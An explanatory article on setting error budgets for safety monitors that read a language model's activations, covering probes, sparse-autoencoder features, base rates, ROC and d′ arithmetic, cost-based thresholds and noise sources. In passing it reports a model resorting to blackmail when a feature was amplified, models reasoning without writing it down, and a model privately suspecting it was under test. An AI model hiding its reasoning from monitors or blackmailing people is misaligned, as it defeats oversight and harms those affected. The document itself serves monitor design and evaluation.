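# Reliability budgets for safety monitors that read a language model's internal signals

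## What these monitors read and what a reliability budget is

A safety monitor for a language model is a program that raises an alarm when something looks harmful, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack or the model doing something its developer never authorised. Many monitors read only the text that the user and the model write, and often pass it to a second language model to judge. Others read the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Those numbers are noisy evidence, so a monitor that relies on them will miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. A reliability budget is the total of misses and false alarms that a monitoring system is allowed, divided among its sources of error.

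One reason to monitor a model's internal signals is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable model could double the bill, whereas the first model has already computed its internal signals by the time the monitor needs them. The other reason is that a model's text may be revealing less of its reasoning, which would leave a monitor that reads only text with less to go on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

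### From a conversation to an alarm

Suppose a user pastes in part of a web server's configuration and asks for a program that breaks into such servers, saying it is for testing their own network. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyberattacks partly because harmful requests in that area look so much like ordinary defensive work. The model splits the text into, say, 300 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a mid-sized model, an activation might be 4,096 numbers long, so a single layer yields about 1.2 million numbers for this conversation.

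A probe is a small classifier that boils them down to one. The simplest sort holds a weight for each of the 4,096 positions. It multiplies each number in a token's activation by the matching weight and adds up the results, averages those sums over the 300 tokens, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

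Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the activation for token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. To train the monitor, a developer collects conversations labelled harmful or benign, runs them through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Kramár and colleagues did this for prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using one layer from the middle of the model. They also tried more elaborate ways of combining many tokens into one score, because in a plain average a long harmless document can outweigh a short harmful request.

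If the expression in the brackets comes to 2.2 for the web-server conversation, the score is 0.90. The operator must choose a threshold, the value above which the monitor raises an alarm. If the threshold is 0.85, the alarm goes off and the operator can block the answer or send the conversation to a person, but at 0.95 the model answers and nobody looks. The score is useful for ranking conversations, but without further work it can't be read as a 90% chance of harm, because developers usually train probes on a mix with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains.

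### Neurons, features and probes

The probe is only one of the signals that a monitor can use. The most direct is a neuron, a single unit inside the model. Reading a neuron takes almost no extra computation because the monitor only copies a value the model has already produced. But the value is hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a high reading may have nothing to do with the harm the operator had in mind.

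Features are an attempt to get around this. A feature is a direction in activation space, that is, a particular pattern across the whole list of numbers, which researchers take to stand for a concept. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

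The *d*'s are the directions in the dictionary, and the *f*'s measure how strongly each is present. Nearly all the *f*'s are zero for any given token, which is what "sparse" means. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation. If it holds 65,536 features, computing all of them takes about 268 million multiplications per token, against 4,096 for the simple probe. A monitor that needs only a handful of features can often compute just those, with few more multiplications than a probe. This shortcut doesn't work for some designs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features and so must compute them all to find the strongest. Someone still has to train the autoencoder and find out what its features represent.

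That last job is harder than it looks. *Circuits Updates* (2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and to similar passages. When the researchers asked a model the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red. Suppressing the other changed nothing, because it concerned the numerical codes for green in web pages. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to pick out the one in each group that would change the model's behaviour. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that most strongly activated each feature. Adding the words each feature promotes and information about what it connects to later in the model improved the score to 0.355.

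The test covered only ten groups and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but the result should still worry anyone who plans to choose a monitor's feature by its label. The same researchers found several features related to "desperation", but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when they amplified it. A monitor needs a feature that is high in harmful cases and low in benign ones, even if the feature doesn't cause the bad behaviour. But a feature that tracks talk about desperation will also be high in many innocent conversations.

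A probe avoids the labelling problem because the developer chooses the property to detect before training it. Training requires labelled examples, and the probe may fail on conversations unlike them. Probes are very cheap to run. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro given a written instruction, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

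Some of the most compute-intensive tools turn activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions helped them notice cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not mention it. But according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the descriptions include invented specific details, and interpreting a single activation requires generating hundreds of tokens.

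Probes are already in use outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind runs them in public versions of Gemini, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes a similar Anthropic system for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that improving, evaluating and deploying techniques that inspect a model's activations directly is more urgent because models are doing more reasoning that they don't write down.

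### Counting the errors

Whether a monitor is reliable enough depends on the traffic it monitors. For example, a service might handle 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its staff can review 2,000 alarms a day, and the operator wants to catch 80% of the harmful conversations. Each alarm covers one conversation, so the conversation is the alarm unit, the unit by which the operator counts and reviews alarms.

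Now give this service a monitor that catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 1% of benign ones. One day's counts would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,079 | 9,899,921 | 10,000,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise one, here 99,999 out of 9,999,900, or 1%. Together, the two rates are the monitor's operating point, and both fall when the operator raises the threshold. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 1 in 100,000. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 100,079, or 0.08%.

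So this monitor sorts 99% of conversations correctly and is close to useless. It raises fifty times as many alarms as the staff can review, and if they picked 2,000 of them at random they would find one or two harmful conversations. Nothing in the TPR or the FPR gives this away, because each describes harmful or benign cases separately and takes no account of how many there are of each. (Nor do AUROC and d′, two common measures of how well scores separate harmful cases from benign ones in general.)

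The reliability budget is the number of misses and false alarms the operator can tolerate. In the running example, it is 20 misses and 1,920 false alarms a day, because catching 80 of the 100 harmful conversations means missing 20, and 2,000 reviews minus 80 correct alarms leaves room for 1,920 false ones.

### Three older kinds of budget

Engineers in other fields have long kept accounts of this sort, and the most careful come from metrology, the science of measurement. In the late 1970s the International Bureau of Weights and Measures asked 32 national laboratories how they worked out the uncertainty of a result. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on which. The eventual rules are in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). A laboratory should list every component of uncertainty and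 whether it estimated each one from the statistics of repeated observations ("Type A") or from other knowledge, such as experience with the instrument ("Type B"), and explain how. In its vocabulary, the JCGM defines an uncertainty budget as a statement of the uncertainty, its components, and how they were calculated and combined.

The combination follows a fixed rule. If *u<sub>i</sub>* is the standard deviation of component *i*, *c<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the result responds to it, and *u<sub>ij</sub>* is the covariance of two components (how far they vary together), then the combined uncertainty *u* satisfies

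$$u^2 = \sum_i c_i^2 u_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j u_{ij}$$

Suppose that a monitor's score varies by 0.3 with the choice of training examples and by 0.4 with the wording of the request. If the two effects are unrelated, the combined uncertainty is 0.5. If they rise and fall together, it is 0.7, and an operator who ignored the covariance would underestimate it. The JCGM also distinguishes random error, which more observations usually reduce, from systematic error, which calls for a correction. For example, if a probe has learned to react to the word "exploit", averaging over more conversations will not remove that error.

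IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plant safe, is a better model than metrology for deciding how much error is acceptable. The JCGM expressly leaves out whether an action is safe given the uncertainty. IEC 61508 grades a safety system by the average probability that it fails when the plant needs it. Level 1 means fewer than one failure in 10 such demands, level 2 fewer than one in 100, and so on up to level 4, with fewer than one in 10,000. Rausand explains in *System Reliability Theory* that the required probability may come from a risk assessment. Engineers then have to keep the failure probability of the whole chain of equipment within that limit. Rausand describes the chain as a sensor, a logic solver that determines the response, and a final element, such as a valve, that carries it out.

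The budget can be divided very unevenly, as component figures in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) show for a system that shuts a valve when pressure gets too high. The pressure sensor has 0.5 dangerous, undetected failures per million hours, the electronics about 0.02, and the valve assembly 2.1. If a plant has one of each and tests them once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average, which gives failure probabilities of roughly 0.0022, 0.0001 and 0.0092. Level 2 allows a total of 0.01. The valve assembly uses nearly all of that, and adding the sensor exceeds the limit. Better electronics would barely change the total, so the plant needs better valves or more frequent tests.

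The same reasoning applies to a monitor, with the probe as sensor, the threshold as logic and the human reviewer as final element. If reviewers dismiss a quarter of the correct alarms, the system cannot catch more than 75% of harmful conversations, however good the probe is. Missing 20 harmful conversations in 100 is a failure probability of 0.2, twice the limit for the standard's weakest level. The comparison is loose because some users, unlike valves, change their behavior to avoid detection. The probability of failure on demand counts only dangerous failures. It excludes the "safe" failures that the 61508 Association lists, which tend to shut a plant down unnecessarily. A monitor's operator cannot set false alarms aside in the same way, because they take up time that reviewers need for real alarms.

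The practice of counting errors as they happen, and deciding beforehand what to do when there are too many, comes from online services. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in its book on running reliable services, starts from the premise that perfect reliability is not worth the cost, because the next improvement may cost 100 times as much as the last. The engineers and the product's developers therefore agree on a target. A service that must answer 99.99% of 2.5 million daily requests may fail 250 of them. The failures permitted over a quarter form an "error budget", and each failure counts against it. Developers may release new versions until the budget runs out. Releases then stop while work shifts to testing and repair.

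In the running example, a model update that added 384 false alarms a day would use 20% of the allowance of 1,920, and the operator could decide in advance how large an increase to tolerate. Misses are harder to count. A web service logs its failed requests, but a missed harmful conversation looks like any other conversation that raised no alarm, so the budget for misses has to rely on estimates. Google's engineers also warn that the same number of errors can do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether they are spread out over time or arrive as one outage. Similarly, twenty misses scattered across many kinds of request may do less damage than twenty from a single trick that always works.

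There is no agreed standard yet for combining these pieces in monitors that read a model's internal signals, and for now each operator chooses its own target rates and way of counting alarms. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it hopes to help establish practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Its *Technical primer* (December 2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

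## Turning traffic and costs into required error rates

An operator that has to choose its own target rates can start from how much traffic it has and how many alarms its staff can review. In the running example, the budget allows 1,920 false alarms a day among 9,999,900 benign conversations. If *R* is the number of alarms the staff can review, *H* the number of harmful conversations and *B* the number of benign ones, the highest FPR the operator can afford is

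$$\text{FPR}_{\max} = \frac{R - \text{TPR}\times H}{B} = \frac{2{,}000 - 0.8\times 100}{9{,}999{,}900} \approx 0.0192\%$$

The limit allows one false alarm for about every 5,200 benign conversations, so a false positive rate of 1% is 52 times too high. Even when a monitor stays within the limit, only 80 of its 2,000 alarms are correct, a precision of 4%.

The operator can only estimate *H*, but the maximum FPR doesn't depend on it much. The maximum is 0.0199% if there are 10 harmful conversations a day instead of 100, and 0.0120% if there are 1,000. Precision varies far more, from 0.4% with 10 harmful conversations a day to 40% with 1,000. A rough estimate of *H* is therefore good enough for setting the FPR, but not for telling reviewers how many of their alarms will be real.

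### The base-rate argument

People who build detectors for computer break-ins have faced the same arithmetic for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Bayes' theorem then gives the precision of a detector. If *p* is the base rate,

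$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\times\text{TPR}}{p\times\text{TPR} + (1-p)\times\text{FPR}}$$

With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of about two-thirds. If it catches 70% of them, precision drops only to 58%. But if the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. When harmful events are this rare, precision depends much more on the FPR than on the TPR. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

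Axelsson argued that 2% precision is too low even when there are few enough alarms to check. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, his site would have about 100 false alarms a day (he counted ten records as one event). Somebody could look at them all, but he expected a security officer who finds nothing 98 times out of 100 to learn to ignore the alarm. He had no experiments on security staff to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and ships. They suggested to him that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

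The running example falls short of that standard, with 24 false alarms for each correct one. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise only 80 false alarms a day, an FPR of 0.0008%. The standard may not apply here, though. Axelsson's officer probably had other duties, whereas people whose job is to review alarms can expect 1 in 25 to be real, and the operator can plant known harmful conversations to check that they are still paying attention. Still, 0.0192% is best treated as the highest FPR that the staff could physically handle, and they may need a lower one to do the job well.

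Operators can also respond to an alarm without investigating it immediately. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times.

Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had FPRs between 10 and 1,000 times too high. The best of those that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, but he doubted that the results would generalise. In one large evaluation, detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, yet their FPRs did not rise. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. Tests of a language-model monitor could easily have the same flaw if its developers put most of their effort into collecting new attacks.

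### Two overlapping distributions

The base-rate argument gives the error rates an operator needs. The usual tool for judging whether a particular monitor can reach them is signal-detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for signals in noisy communication channels. Green and Swets wrote the classic text on it in 1966. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates it with someone out on a foggy night who wonders whether a person is approaching. Footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline combine into an overall strength of evidence. That strength varies from night to night, even when the truth is the same, but on average it is higher when somebody is there.

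A monitor's score works the same way. When plotted, the scores of benign conversations form one hump, and the scores of harmful conversations form a second hump further to the right that overlaps the first. The threshold is a vertical line across both. The TPR is the fraction of the harmful hump's area to the right of the line, and the FPR is the same fraction for the benign hump. Because the humps overlap, no threshold avoids both misses and false alarms.

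Sliding the line from right to left raises both rates. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every position gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The curve for a monitor no better than chance follows the diagonal between these points, while the curve for a good monitor climbs steeply at the left edge. AUROC is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a monitor no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It also equals the probability that a random harmful conversation scores above a random benign one.

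The other summary is d′, the distance between the centres of the two humps, measured in standard deviations. If both humps are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the two error rates at any single threshold are enough to calculate it:

$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR})$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.975) is 1.96. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, use an example in which benign scores average 0, harmful scores average 2 and both have a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the TPR is 93.3% and the FPR is 30.9%. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers them to 69.1% and 6.7%, but d′ is 2 at both thresholds.

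The theory's main contribution is to treat how well a score distinguishes cases separately from where somebody has put the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate this with an example from radiology. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which people found disturbing and mysterious. This was partly because the radiologists had different thresholds for calling an image positive. The profession later told them to go through all the images with a low threshold first, then re-examine the positives with a high one.

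To connect d′ with AUROC, draw one harmful and one benign score at random and subtract the benign one. On average the difference is d′ standard deviations. Its own standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. The harmful score is higher whenever the difference is above zero, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92.

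A probe score between 0 and 1 can't be normally distributed, so it makes more sense to calculate d′ from the number the probe computes before squeezing it into that range. AUROC is the same either way, because the squeezing doesn't change the order of the scores.

### How much separation the running example needs

The operator wants a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 0.0192%. Since *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.000192) is −3.55, d′ has to be about 4.39, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.999. The threshold sits 3.55 standard deviations above the average score for benign conversations, and the average score for harmful conversations is another 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold.

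These are demanding numbers. Assuming normal distributions of equal variance, weaker monitors would do as follows:

| AUROC | d′ | Harmful conversations caught per day at an FPR of 0.0192% | False alarms per day if the monitor has to catch 80 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 4 | 1,660,000 |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 11 | 690,000 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 40 | 72,000 |
| 0.99905 | 4.39 | 80 | 1,920 |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 misses 89 of every 100 harmful conversations here, even though that score looks excellent in a paper. AUROC averages the detection rate over every FPR from 0 to 100%, but this operator can only use FPRs up to 0.0192%. The seemingly small gain from 0.95 to 0.99 nearly quadruples the number of harmful conversations caught.

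Real monitors can do even worse than the normal model predicts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe on a tool-using model that had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases with an unsafe action at a threshold meant to give a 5% FPR. In another of Gao's experiments, retraining a probe to do well at FPRs below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but, at the threshold, raised its TPR from 78% to 81% and cut its FPR from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao calls that result exploratory, but it shows that the monitor with the best AUROC can have worse error rates at the threshold a developer uses.

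The forum post *PSA: Consider alternatives to AUROC when reporting classifier metrics for alignment* recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting ROC curves on logarithmic scales so that the low-FPR region is visible. This would help a great deal, but the running example requires an FPR of 0.02%, a fifth of the lowest rate recommended.

### Unequal spreads and awkward tails

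The figures in the table depend on both humps being normal and equally wide. This can be checked by plotting *z*(TPR) against *z*(FPR) for many thresholds, which should give a straight line with a slope of 1, as Swets explains. A straight line with a different slope means that the humps are normal but not equally wide, and the slope is the benign standard deviation divided by the harmful one. In that case d′ changes with the threshold, so a value measured at an FPR of 5% can't be reused at 0.0192%.

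The difference can be enormous. If *s* is the standard deviation of harmful scores divided by that of benign scores, and *m* is the distance between the means in benign standard deviations, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi\left(\frac{m - 3.55}{s}\right)$$

at the FPR that the running example requires. Take three monitors that all have an AUROC of 0.95. If harmful scores are spread as widely as benign ones, the monitor catches 11 harmful conversations a day. If they are spread twice as widely, it catches 53, because many of them lie far out to the right. If they are spread half as widely, it catches about one a month. The AUROC needed to reach the 80% target varies too, from 0.990 when harmful scores are twice as spread out to 0.9998 when they are half as spread out.

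The humps also don't have to be normal. The far right end of the benign hump matters most, because a tiny group of unusual conversations there can use up the whole budget. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million conversations come from people such as penetration testers, and their requests score just like harmful ones. At the threshold that catches 80% of harmful conversations, the monitor also flags 8,000 of theirs. False alarms rise from 1,920 a day to about 9,900, while the AUROC falls by only 0.0005. To get back to 1,920, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the monitor caught only 19 harmful conversations a day.

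Raising the threshold causes more misses and does not always improve precision. The effect on precision depends on whether the harmful or the benign scores have the heavier tail, that is, which thin out more slowly at high values. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) works out the mathematics for experiments that compare a treated group with a control group, and the same mathematics applies to harmful and benign scores. If the harmful scores have the heavier tail, the ratio of TPR to FPR grows without limit as the threshold rises, and precision rises with it. If the benign scores have the heavier tail, the ratio eventually shrinks towards zero, and a higher threshold makes precision worse. This could well happen with a probe for cyberattacks, because a harmless chapter of a security textbook may contain more talk of exploits than any real attacker's request.

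Estimating the shape of the tail from a modest sample and extrapolating from it may be unreliable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) applied five checks, fixed in advance, to scores from a standard test of toxic language. The checks caught three kinds of false positive, and tail shape added no information beyond what the bulk of the scores already gave. This was only one benchmark, and monitors may behave differently. Without extrapolation, however, an operator needs a lot of benign data. At an FPR of 0.0192%, a test set of 1,000 benign conversations would produce about 0.2 false alarms on average, so finding none would prove very little.

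### What the threshold implies about the cost of a miss

So far the FPR has come from the size of the review team. One can also start from costs and ask where the threshold should be. Let *q* be the probability that a conversation with a given score is harmful. If the monitor raises an alarm, there is a probability of 1 − *q* that the operator pays for a false alarm. If it stays silent, there is a probability of *q* that the operator pays for a miss. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

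$$q\times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-q)\times C_{\text{false alarm}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) are the base-rate odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among harmful conversations than among benign ones. So the monitor should raise an alarm when

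$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Landy derives the same rule and points out that its two parts can favor opposite thresholds. An airport baggage screener hardly ever sees a bomb, which favors a high threshold, but missing one would be a disaster, which favors a low one. He also cites evidence that when one outcome is rare, people tend to move their threshold in the correct direction but not far enough. So it is probably a mistake for an operator to set a monitor's threshold by feel.

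The rule also works backwards, and shows what a given threshold assumes about the cost of a miss. In the running example, the harmful curve is about 384 times as high as the benign one at the threshold. The base-rate odds are 1 to 99,999. If a review costs $5, the threshold is the right one only if

$$C_{\text{miss}} = \frac{99{,}999 \times \$5}{384} \approx \$1{,}300$$

(Reviewers also spend $5 on each correct alarm, but allowing for this changes the answer by only about $5.)

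Catching one more harmful conversation would cost about $1,300, even though the average cost is $125. The 2,000 reviews cost $10,000 and find 80 harmful conversations, but most of those 80 score well above the threshold. Conversations right at the threshold are much less likely to be harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 260 of them to find one.

A cost of $1,300 seems too low for missing a serious cyberattack. If the true figure is $1 million, the rule gives a far lower threshold, with about 208,000 false alarms a day. The monitor would catch 99 of the 100 harmful conversations, and the reviews would cost about $1 million a day. At $1 million each, the extra 19 catches would be worth $19 million. An operator that believes the $1 million figure should therefore hire more reviewers or find a cheaper way to check alarms, instead of treating the figure of 2,000 as fixed. However, a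 miss costs only the harm that a review would have prevented, and many harmful conversations would have led to nothing.

Gao describes two approaches: catching as much as possible within a limit on false alarms, and maximising benefits minus costs. In practice the limit is easier to agree on, because nobody has to put a value on avoiding a miss. But the limit still implies a value, which is worth working out.

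### Alarms that cost a review and alarms that block a user

The $5 is an assumption, and it applies only if a person reads the conversation. A false alarm can also stop the model from answering someone who did nothing wrong. Blocking takes no reviewer's time, so the size of the team no longer limits the number of alarms. The limit comes from how much a wrongful block costs the user and the company, which is harder to put a figure on. The answer matters a lot. For the same monitor with a d′ of 4.39, and the same $1,300 for a miss, the cost rule gives:

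| Cost of one false alarm | False alarms per day | Harmful conversations caught per day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 | 7,200 | 89 |
| $5 | 1,920 | 80 |
| $100 | 115 | 56 |

Companies have published some figures on how often they block users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines a probe with a separate language model to stop requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tried it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow" deployment, which usually means the system scores traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At that rate, the system in the running example would block 5,000 conversations a day, two and a half times what the staff could review. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the FPR could be a little lower than 0.05%.

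Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the company's original system, which had added 0.38% to refusals of harmless queries. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the paper also gives the previous generation's refusal rate on production traffic as 0.073%, and the drop from that is closer to a third. Two intermediate versions refused fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they needed much more computing power and the company's testers found more serious ways around them.

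The same system shows how much the tolerable FPR depends on what a flag triggers. Its probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 conversations a day in the running example. That would be far too many if each flag led to a human review or a refusal. But a flag only sends the conversation to the second classifier, which takes some extra computation and which the user never notices.

Figures on what each error costs are harder to find. Gao states that the experiments did not measure the costs of review and blocking. There is indirect evidence that companies take the cost of blocking seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false positives. It continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology,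 where the same knowledge can help or harm.

Biology also shows why an average rate of wrongful blocks can mislead. If 0.05% of all conversations are wrongly blocked, and all of those are about biology, which makes up 1% of traffic, a biologist loses one conversation in 20 while most other users never see a refusal. Probes may be especially prone to this problem. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

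## Measuring the noise in neuron and feature signals

Some errors in a score average out over repeated measurements, but others, such as a probe's tendency to flag harmless biology, persist. To find out whether a signal can meet an FPR of 0.0192%, an operator has to measure the two kinds of error separately.

### Input noise, build error and population error

Input noise comes from incidental details of a single conversation, such as whether the user writes "break into" or "gain access to". Build error arises when the developer makes the detector, because a different random starting point or sample of training examples would have produced a detector that ranks some conversations higher and others lower. Population error affects a whole group of conversations in the same way, such as those in French or those with penetration testers.

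An operator can estimate each source of noise by repeating the measurement with one thing changed. Rerunning the same text through the same model doesn't help, because it gives practically the same number.

- For input noise, rewrite a few hundred conversations five ways each, without changing what the user is asking for, and calculate how much the scores vary within each set of five.
- For build error, make the detector five times and compare the five scores for the same text. Subtract each detector's average score first, because a detector that scores everything 0.2 too high only needs a threshold that is 0.2 higher.
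- For population error, sort benign conversations by language, subject or type of user and compare the group averages. Small differences will arise by chance. With 100 conversations in a group and a standard deviation of 1, the average varies by about 0.1 even if there is no population error at all.

If the three errors are unrelated, and the operator averages the scores of *n* rewordings and *K* detectors, the variance that remains is roughly

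$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{input}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{build}}}{K} + \sigma^2_{\text{population}}$$

Averaging over rewordings takes a lot of compute in live traffic, because the model has to process each rewording. Averaging over detectors takes much less, since they can all read the same activations, although somebody has to train them. Population error remains no matter how large *n* and *K* are. The operator has to correct it with training examples from the affected group, a separate threshold for that group, or a different signal.

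### What the noise costs

In the running example the monitor needs a d′ of 4.39. Suppose that extra noise widens both humps, and that the added variance is a fraction *r* of the variance already there. The means stay where they were, so

$$d'_{\text{noisy}} = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{1+r}}$$

If *r* is 0.25, d′ falls from 4.39 to 3.93. To keep the FPR at 0.0192%, the operator has to raise the threshold, which lowers the TPR to Φ(3.93 − 3.55), or about 65%. The monitor then misses 35 harmful conversations a day instead of 20. If nobody notices the noise and the threshold stays the same, the TPR drops only to 77%, but false alarms rise from 1,920 a day to about 7,500. Noise that was absent from the test data will therefore probably show up first as a sharp rise in false alarms.

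Whether the operator can repair this depends on where the noise comes from. If it is all input noise, averaging the detector's scores over five rewordings of the input cuts *r* to 0.05 and brings the TPR back to 77%. If it is all build error, averaging over rewordings doesn't help, but averaging the scores of five detectors gives the same improvement.

The penetration testers whose requests score just like attacks are an extreme case of population error, but a smaller shift in scores also adds many false alarms. If 2% of benign conversations score one standard deviation higher on average than the rest, that 2% produces about 1,080 false alarms a day at the original threshold, bringing the total to 2,960.

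### Single neurons

Imagine a neuron that responds to both exploit code and chess notation, which are unrelated. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contains chess notation, and a fifth of those exceed the threshold, they produce 2,000 false alarms a day and use up the whole budget. Rewording the conversations wouldn't help, because they would still contain chess notation. Most of the error is therefore population error, even though the readings look like random noise to someone who expects the neuron to detect exploits.

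An operator can look for it in ordinary traffic, since a test set of attacks and typical harmless requests may contain no chess. They could rank a million benign conversations by the neuron's value and read the top 192, which are the ones that would raise an alarm at an FPR of 0.0192%.

Features don't always give a better signal than neurons, even though they should separate such mixtures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Chaudhary and Geiger, who found features worse than neurons at disentangling geographic facts.

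### How reliable features are

A feature can miss cases that its label implies. For example, a dictionary may contain one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then stay at zero on "lion" because the specific one is active instead, which researchers call feature absorption. A "malware" feature could fail on ransomware in the same way. If 30 of the 100 harmful conversations were about ransomware and the feature was zero on all of them, the TPR could not exceed 70% at any useful threshold. A related problem is splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A monitor that reads only one of them misses cases that the others cover.

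Features also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, and changed only the random numbers that set the starting weights. They then paired up the features of two dictionaries so that the directions matched as closely as possible. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activation. The researchers counted a feature as shared if both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same counterpart. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity near 0.)

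Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared only 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Designs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features were less stable than an older design.

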